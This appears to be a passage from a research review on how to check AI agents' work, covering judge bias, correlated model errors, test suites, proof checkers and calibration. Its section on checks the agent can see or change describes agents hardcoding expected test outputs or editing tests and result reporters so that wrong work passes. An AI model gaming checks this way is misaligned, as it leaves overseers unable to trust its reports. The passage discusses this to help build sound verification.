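### Why 0.99 here and near chance elsewhere

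An AUROC of 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the results of Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on finished patches. Those reviewers were also fresh instances of the same model, so the new conversation cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from how the two groups collected their patches.

Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench issues that an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve. They gave each model the issue and the code and had it write a patch in a single pass, without running anything. A patch written this way can fail for reasons a careful reader can see, such as ignoring half of the issue. Selecting issues that a weak model failed to solve ensures that some patches will fail, but those failures may still be easy to spot.

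Kaddour and colleagues used patches from agents that worked on each task for up to about 15 minutes. An agent that can explore the code and revise its work may remove the obvious faults, so the remaining failures are more likely to depend on details that the reviewer cannot check by reading.

Neither group tested its reviewers on the other's patches, so this explanation is an inference. A reader of the researchers' post noticed that most judges rated GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and asked whether the issues were too easy or the ratings carried little information. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is good evidence of a bias because the patches were the same, but the 0.99 itself is weak evidence of how well a fresh reviewer would do on harder work.

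### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect in how models continue after a mistake. He inserted the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop when the error is in the model's reply:

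$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics it was 97%, meaning the model corrected errors in its own reply only 3% as often as errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

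Tsui traces this to training data. The conversations commonly used to train chat models contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake, whereas text generated by reasoning models contains many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

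This is consistent with the finding that reasoning left the bias in ratings unchanged. Tsui measured whether a model rechecks a mistake without being told to, which reasoning models learn to do. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating, so the models needed no reminder to recheck their work, but still rated it too generously.

The 64.5% figure also overstates how much a new conversation can help, because the models could recognise most of the inserted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a new conversation as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably lacked the knowledge or skill to see the rest.

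### Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a different bias, which appears when a judge compares its own text with someone else's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles without being told who wrote them. The models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could tell its own from those written by people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, self-preference grew roughly in line with recognition.

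A new conversation does not remove this bias, because the judge can still recognise its own style. But the judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates bias from justified preference using tasks with known answers, and reports that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but on those questions they were more biased towards their own answers.

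Even an unjustified preference may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and it will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let $s_J(x, a, r)$ be the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $a$ to a better answer $r$ on question $x$. With $o_J$ for the judge's own wrong answer and $o_K$ for the other model's, the true self-preference is

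$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[s_J(x, o_J, r) - s_J(x, o_K, r)\bigr]$$

They applied this test to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 16 models in all. On average, the judge's general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

On a reading-comprehension test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%. The adjusted figure of −7.6 points implies that it gave other models' wrong answers about 41%. Gemma 2 9B did favour itself on open-ended instructions, where 22.9 of its original 43.5 points remained after the adjustment. The models in this study are old, but the result suggests that favouritism, the reason for replacing the judge, is often a smaller problem than the judge's inability to assess answers to questions it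 can't solve.

### Judges from the same family and from other families

In a larger study, Lu and colleagues compared self-judging with judging by other models. In their main comparison, each of 21 trained models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged its own solutions and those of the other models. Two models counted as members of the same family if, for example, both were Qwen3 models of different sizes.

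They measured each pair by its verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. This is the expected improvement in accuracy if the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. They tested this prediction on 144 pairs of smaller models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the predicted and actual gains matched more closely with ten attempts than with three.

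The reasoning models barely improved their own answers by judging them. They brought small gains when they judged other models in their own family and the largest gains when they judged models from other families. The false positive rate explains much of this. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training made models worse at filtering their own answers but better at filtering answers from other families.

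To test whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Models accepted wrong answers more often from models whose solutions were more like their own. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

The study's design makes it hard to tell how much a particular agent would benefit from a judge in a different model family. First, the averages hold the judge fixed and vary the solver, whereas choosing a judge for an agent means holding the solver fixed and varying the judge. Second, when the judge is strong, the solvers from other families are mostly weaker than it is, so their answers leave more room for improvement and contain mistakes that are easier to find. Part of the cross-family advantage would therefore appear even if family made no difference.

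The families are also not fully separate. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, and the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. The similarity measure is a better guide than the family name, and it supports choosing a judge whose solutions look different from the agent's.

A small comparison of two model families by Kaddour and colleagues shows no benefit from having a different family judge a coding agent's patches. On GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both had an AUROC of 0.55. On Gemini's patches, Gemini scored 0.57 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.39. These figures are very imprecise because the comparison used only 25 tasks, but they give no reason to expect that using another developer's model will make up for a lack of necessary evidence in a review.

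### Why shared errors matter

A simple model shows what similarity costs. Suppose an author answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The judge, which would also get 80 right, answers each question itself and accepts the author's answer only if the two match. A wrong answer then gets through only if the judge is also wrong and makes the same mistake, so the false positive rate (FPR) is

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{author wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

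The next table compares three judges with the same accuracy.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent, one in three shared mistakes identical | 64 of 80 | 1.3 of 20 | 98% | 18 points |
| Judge fails on 12 of the author's 20 errors, 60% of them identically | 72 of 80 | 7.2 of 20 | 91% | 11 points |
| Judge gives the same answer every time | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 |

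All three judges are equally good at the task, so a benchmark score would not distinguish them. The last one always agrees with the author, so its verdict adds nothing. It also accepts every right answer, so it would look excellent if tested only on successful work.

Different models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

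Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more. As models get more accurate, their remaining errors seem to become more alike, even across companies. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

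Shared errors limit voting as well as judging. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model is easy to identify only after marking the answers, but a group with independent errors would probably have beaten it.

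### When the judge is weaker than the author

A judge may be too weak to help even if its errors differ from the author's. Filtering with a judge raises accuracy only if the judge accepts a larger share of right answers (its recall) than of wrong ones (its false positive rate). It lowers accuracy if the judge accepts wrong answers more readily, as GPT-4 did on graph colouring. In the selection experiment on AIME problems, a stronger verifier from another model family slightly improved the choices, and a weaker one slightly worsened them.

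A weak judge can do more damage if it can replace answers than if it can only reject them. Suppose the author model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge would get 60 right by answering them itself. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject at least 30 of the author's right answers. If the system then uses the judge's answer wherever the two disagree, every final answer is the judge's, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

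Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. It also overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, when they repeated its mistakes.

When a task has no single short answer, a judge that cannot solve it has to rely on signs of quality that are easier to recognise than correctness, such as clear structure, confident explanations and code that follows the project's conventions. A capable author's failed work usually has these too. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study called failing patches "minimal" and "focused", and both descriptions may have been accurate. Prompting the judge to look for bugs shifts its attention away from these signs, with the mixed results described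 earlier, but does not give it knowledge it lacks.

### Combining several weak judges

If no single judge is good enough, several together may be. Averaging their scores gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that gives better judges more weight and needs few answers marked right or wrong to identify them.

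Weaver turns each judge's scores into yes/no votes and discards judges that appear uninformative. It then estimates how often each remaining judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the judges' errors are independent, how often two of them agree depends only on these rates and the overall share of right answers, which Weaver estimates from about 1% of the questions. With 33 judges, there are 66 unknown rates but 561 observable frequencies (33 acceptance rates and 528 pairwise agreements), so Weaver can search for the rates that best fit these frequencies.

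Finally, it combines the votes $s_1, \dots, s_m$ on an answer using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s_1, \dots, s_m)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s_1, \dots, s_m)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{P(s_i \mid \text{right})}{P(s_i \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose half of all answers are right, and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge accepts an answer, the probability that it is right rises from 50% to 73%. If a second, independent judge with the same rates also accepts it, the probability rises to 88%. But if the second judge always votes with the first, the probability stays at 73%, while a calculation that assumes independence still gives 88%. Shared errors therefore make the combined verdict less useful and make it seem more reliable than it is.

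In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters judged them. The benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and two sets of questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

| | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
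|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 68.2 |
| Simple average of ten top-ranked judges | 75.4 | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Majority vote of the answers | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| At least one of 100 answers right | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Self-verification did no better than taking the first answer. (The paper reports an average of 66.9, but the four self-verification scores average 68.2.) Simply averaging ten judges did worse than taking the first answer in both mathematics and science, although all ten ranked highly on a benchmark for judges. Weaver recovered about 82% of the possible gain and slightly outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which averaged 86.7% with one attempt.

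These results are strong evidence that the weighting matters, but a user might not match them. One refinement the researchers tried groups questions by the share of generated answers that were right, which can't be calculated without the answer key. The method also needs more than 30 judgements for each of 100 answers, although a small model trained to imitate the combined verdict kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

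Adding judges also brought smaller and smaller gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases the judges share on hard questions. Weaver performed especially poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems from 2024, where very few of the generated answers were right.

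## How reliable are tests, solvers and proof checkers?

Model judges often make the same mistakes as the agents they judge. Test suites and proof checkers avoid this problem because they are ordinary programs, and an agent's confident closing message has no effect on them. However, they check only what someone has specified.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a HumanEval task in which a function must return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function picked out the positive numbers but also cut off their decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the benchmark's tests used only whole numbers.

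The table ranks mechanical checks by what a pass guarantees, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | How wrong work can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement does not express what people meant |
| Plan validator | The plan reaches the goal in a formal model of the task | The model leaves out something that matters |
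| Solver | The answer is right, if the solver has no bugs | A bug, or a mistake in translating the problem |
| Tests written by people | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | The error affects only untested inputs |
| Tests written by the agent | The code does what the agent expected on the inputs it chose | The agent misunderstood the task |

For the positive-numbers function, a programmer could write a formal requirement that the output contain exactly the positive elements of the input, unchanged and in order. A proof that a function meets this requirement would cover every possible list, and no such proof exists for the function that cuts off decimals. But if the programmer required only that every number in the output be positive, a function that always returned an empty list would meet the requirement.

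A plan validator simulates each action and checks that its preconditions hold. If the formal model of a delivery problem omits fuel, the validator can accept a plan that leaves the truck stranded.

Solvers search for an answer themselves. When a satisfiability solver finds an assignment that makes a formula true, a short program can check that assignment. When the solver reports that no such assignment exists, it has no example to check. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* warns that automated provers can have bugs and that ensuring their results are correct can be difficult. Many satisfiability solvers can therefore write out a proof that no assignment exists, which a separate, simpler program checks.

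Tests written by the agent are the least reliable because misreading the task can lead it to write both wrong code and a test that checks for the wrong result. In the Reflexion experiments, some wrong solutions passed the model's own tests. Such tests can also reject correct code, but they are still useful for catching crashes and slips.

### The model proposes and a checker decides

LLM-Modulo, a design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a model that is good at suggesting plans with checkers that can tell whether the plans work. It runs in a loop:

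1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A converter, which may also be a model, puts the plan into a format that the checkers can read.
3. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, for example by simulating the plan, while soft critics assess matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. If any hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt and the model tries again.
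5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts a plan or the budget runs out.

The hard critics check the plan, whereas in Self-Refine the model checks its own output. If the critics are sound and cover every requirement, any plan the system returns is correct, however poor the model is at planning. A weak model makes the system take longer or fail to return a plan. GPT-4 benefited from a sound verifier on planning and puzzle problems, but many problems remained unsolved after 15 attempts.

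The guarantee also depends on the formal model of the task. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can help write it, with people checking the result. This makes good use of experts' time, because one correct formal model of a warehouse can be used to check thousands of plans. It is less helpful for one-off tasks, where writing the formal model may take longer than checking the plan by hand.

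### Why retrying cannot make up for a weak check

The same loop is common with unit tests in place of a sound checker. The agent keeps trying until something passes. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $t$ the chance that the check passes right work, and $f$ the chance that it passes wrong work. An attempt passes with probability

$$q = pt + (1-p)f$$

For the first pass to come on attempt $k$ and be right, the previous $k-1$ attempts must all fail the check. The probability of this is $(1-q)^{k-1}\,pt$. Adding these up for a limit of $K$ attempts gives the chance that the loop returns a right result:

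$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-q)^{k-1}\,pt = \frac{pt}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^K\right)$$

The last factor is the chance that anything passes within $K$ attempts. Dividing by it leaves the chance that an accepted result is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The formula no longer contains $K$, so the result is as trustworthy after a thousand attempts as after one. This is the precision formula from the hundred-task example, with $p$ as the base rate, $t$ as recall and $f$ as the false positive rate. The next table assumes that the check passes all correct work ($t = 1$).

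| Share of wrong work that passes | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| 1% | 99% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |
| 0 (sound) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test suite that rejects 95% of wrong answers is good enough for a model that succeeds half the time, but not for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. With a single attempt, the weaker model would return a right answer on 1% of tasks and a wrong one on 5%, and the user would know it had failed on the other 94%. With up to 50 attempts, it would return a right answer on 16% of tasks and a wrong one on 79%. Retrying solves more tasks, but it also turns most of the failures the user would have known about into wrong answers that pass the tests.

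Rejecting correct work does less harm when the checker almost never accepts wrong work, because the agent can try again. Otherwise it matters as much as accepting wrong work, since the checker affects precision only through the ratio of $t$ to $f$. A test suite that rejects half of all correct solutions lowers precision as much as one that accepts twice as many wrong ones.

### Retrying on HumanEval and MBPP

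Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated this limit early on. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to check solutions, and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. Their models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. For most models, they collected 200 solutions per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models' passing solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of retrying against these tests could make those models as accurate as a single attempt by GPT-4o.

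The researchers suggest that weaker models write fragile solutions that exploit gaps in the tests. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern without this explanation. A lower $p$ means a larger share of passing solutions is wrong, even if each wrong solution is no more likely to pass. Separating the two explanations would require comparing $f$ across models on the same problems.

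Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems analysed, more than 10% of the solutions that passed the tests were wrong. Some failed on inputs that the original tests did not include, such as an empty list. Another, meant to sort a list of number words, dropped the duplicates.

Passing solutions were also more likely to be wrong the more attempts they had taken. The formula doesn't predict this because it applies to a single problem with a fixed $p$, whereas a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. The easy ones pass within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones.

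Stroebl and colleagues build a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of the problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass all right solutions and 25% of wrong ones. These values imply the following results:

| Attempts allowed | Right solution accepted | Wrong solution accepted | Nothing accepted |
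|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

On the first attempt, 84% of accepted solutions are right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. From the third attempt on, each attempt therefore adds more wrong solutions than right ones.

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong acceptance. If a wrong solution costs $C$ times as much as a right one is worth, and computing is free, an attempt pays only if the chance that its accepted solution is right exceeds

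$$\frac{C}{1+C}$$

With $C = 1$ the threshold is 50%, so two attempts are best. With $C = 4$ it is 80%, so the agent should try once. With $C = 10$ it is 91%, and the agent should not try at all. In the experiments with real solutions, the best number of attempts at $C = 4$ was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty for wrong solutions was small, some models benefited from many more attempts.

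These models are old, and current ones solve nearly all such short problems. The limit now matters for harder tasks, where each attempt is still unlikely to succeed and good tests are more difficult to write.

### Right answers from wrong mathematics

For mathematics problems, the usual check compares the final answer with a known one. This works well if the user wants only the number, but a right answer does not show that the reasoning is valid. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read, step by step, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models' solutions to school competition problems and harder olympiad-style ones. They counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but its reasoning contained a substantial error.

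One problem gave a quadratic $ax^2 + bx + c$ that stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1, and asked for the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$. The model assumed that the quadratic equals 1, −1 and 1 at $x = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, which gives 17. It then checked that this quadratic meets the condition, which shows that 17 is possible, and gave 17 as the maximum. The answer is right, but the model did not prove that no larger value is possible. In another case, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer after writing seven headed steps that described how someone might solve the problem but included none of the calculations.

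False positives, solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, persisted however many attempts the models made, and Qwen2.5-Math 72B produced proportionally more of them on harder benchmarks. They also inflated pass@$k$, because with enough attempts at least one is likely to be a false positive. Choosing the best-scoring attempt instead gave a lower rate of false positives. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested at finding the faulty reasoning, did not detect it reliably enough to be a good substitute for human readers.

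The study did not include reasoning models, so its rates probably don't apply to current systems, but the check still has the same weakness. This matters most in training, where rewarding a right answer also rewards whatever reasoning led to it, and in research, where people often want the argument itself.

### Patches that pass the tests

The maintainers of a software project apply a stricter standard than passing a test suite when they decide whether to accept a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

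They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted at the time, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Approval rates averaged 35 points below the test results before the adjustment and 24 points below after it.

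The adjustment is reasonable but imperfect, because it assumes that the maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and that they never approve a bad one. The low figure for human patches also shows how inconsistent expert review can be. The reviewers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious.

The maintainers recorded whether a patch failed to fix the problem, broke other code or was poorly written. They rejected many patches for code quality alone, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests accepted broken code. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The results are good evidence that a patch can pass the tests without being finished work, but they don't measure how often the tests accept code that doesn't work.

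The study found that the tests rarely rejected acceptable patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a failed patch on only one of those tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated: models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks.

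OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true share could be higher, because tasks that the filter did not flag got no further review.

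Most of the faults are in what the tests check. Some tests reject working solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Others cover too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Some instructions are also misleading or contradict the tests.

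Retrying does not help when a test requires a detail that the task does not state. Working solutions will keep failing unless the agent guesses the detail, remembers the original patch from training, or finds a way around the test.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Tests with poor coverage could account for most of those points, so the excess is not clear evidence of memorisation.

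The audit also affects Kaddour and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of success and 35% passed. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and, as an extreme assumption, the tests for all 30 wrongly rejected a good patch. The real success rate would then be 65%, and the model would have been overconfident by 8 points instead of 38. Wrong labels also pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the reviewers may have been better at telling good patches from bad ones than their scores suggest.

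### Checks that the agent can see or change

The value of $f$ depends on both the check and the kind of wrong work the agent produces, although we have so far treated it as a fixed property of the check. A test suite that catches 95% of ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer of those that remain after an agent has spent hours working to pass it.

Suppose a test suite checks a function on three inputs. A program that simply stores and returns the three expected outputs will pass without computing anything. A model that can see the tests may write this program, either deliberately or by patching one failing case after another, while a model that cannot see them is very unlikely to. Training can also produce this behavior without any intention on the model's part. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect checks may learn to exploit them instead of solving the task.

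If optimisation raised the share of wrong work that passes from 5% to 50%, accepted results from a model with a 5% success rate would be right about 10% of the time, down from 51%. An agent that can edit the tests, or the program that reports their results, can make everything pass. If it does, $t$ and $f$ are both 1, precision falls to $p$, and a pass gives no information about whether the work is correct.

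Developers can protect the final tests by keeping them where the agent cannot read or change them, and by running them on a clean copy of the finished work. Visible tests are still useful while the agent is working, as long as acceptance depends on different tests, as in OWE-Bench.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. An agent learns something about the tests from each pass or fail, so one that can submit hundreds of times can adapt to them without ever seeing them. Limiting submissions slows this down, and drawing new test cases for the final decision avoids it.

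### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker comes closest to a check that an agent can safely optimise against. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. Its kernel, which accepts or rejects each proof, is small compared with the tools that help people and models write proofs. A model can produce a proof by any method, including thousands of failed attempts, because the kernel should accept only valid proofs.

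The kernel is still a program and could contain a bug. One protection is a second, separately written checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete alternative to the official checker for the current version of Lean. The new checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one and can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A false proof would have to get past both programs, which is unlikely unless they share an error. Carneiro has also proved parts of the kernel correct.

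People can also undermine a proof without exploiting a bug in the checker. Lean lets users add new axioms, including false ones, and leave steps unproved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, which should show no axioms beyond the three standard ones. A malicious file might instead change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. Lean's reference manual recommends external checkers and a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, which it says include proofs from "unaligned AI".

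With these precautions, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what people intended. If someone defines "prime number" so that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all primes, because no number can be a counterexample. Lean cannot detect this mistake, because it checks the proof against the definition it was given.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example of how checker and reader divide the work. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has three variables or their negations. It states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. An OpenAI model disproved it by finding a faster algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's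 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), for a formula with $m$ clauses:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Up to the constant factor hidden by $O(\cdot)$, the exponent is $n$ times $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, and this ratio shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$, which contradicts the hypothesis.

OpenAI published a Lean proof along with the paper. The checker verifies that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, so nobody has to search the derivation for a gap. People still have to read the definitions to confirm that the theorem is about 3-SAT as computer scientists understand it, with ordinary formulas and a running time that counts steps in the usual way. If the definitions let a machine search through every assignment in a single step, a fast algorithm would be easy to find but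 wouldn't show that 3-SAT can be solved quickly in the usual sense.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked the Lean theorem the day after the announcement and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly states the intended result, although with a weaker bound than the paper's. He did not assess the proof and did not need to, because Lean checks it. The exponent in the Lean version contains $(\log\log n)^2$ where the paper has $\log\log n$, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). Both versions refute the hypothesis, but the Lean proof does not cover the paper's sharper bound, so anyone who wants to rely on that bound has to read the mathematics.

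People also have to work out what a correctly proved result means. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Within two days, the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs for people to study. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that the algorithm gives no new results for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and that results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true.

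The theorem also does not provide a faster solver. Szeider calculated that the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

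## Can a model's confidence be made to match its success rate?

When a proof checker can verify an answer, users don't need a confidence estimate, but most tasks have no such check, so users have to decide how far to rely on the model's estimated probability of success. Coding agents often overestimate this probability by tens of percentage points. Developers can usually bring average confidence close to the actual success rate if they have some labelled results. It is much harder to make confidence reliably higher for successes than for failures, and a method that works on one kind of task may not work on another.

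### Where a confidence score comes from

The cheapest signal is the answer's likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. For an answer of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words) $t_1, \dots, t_L$ to a question $x$, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Longer answers get lower total log-probabilities, so researchers often divide by the length $L$. Likelihood also depends on wording, since "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability even when both are right. Reasoning models have usually chosen an answer in their reasoning before they write it out, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this inflates the answer's probability.

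P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced this measure and tested it on models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and story completion. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but they judged an answer better when they were first shown several of their other answers to the same question.

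A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when a company does not reveal token probabilities. Damani and colleagues review a 2023 study that found chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, and another that found stated percentages were overconfident. Both findings can be true, because stated percentages can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be too high.

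The remaining common signal is agreement among repeated answers. Simple counting treats "Paris" and "It is Paris" as different, so semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, first groups answers by meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, a simple version is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

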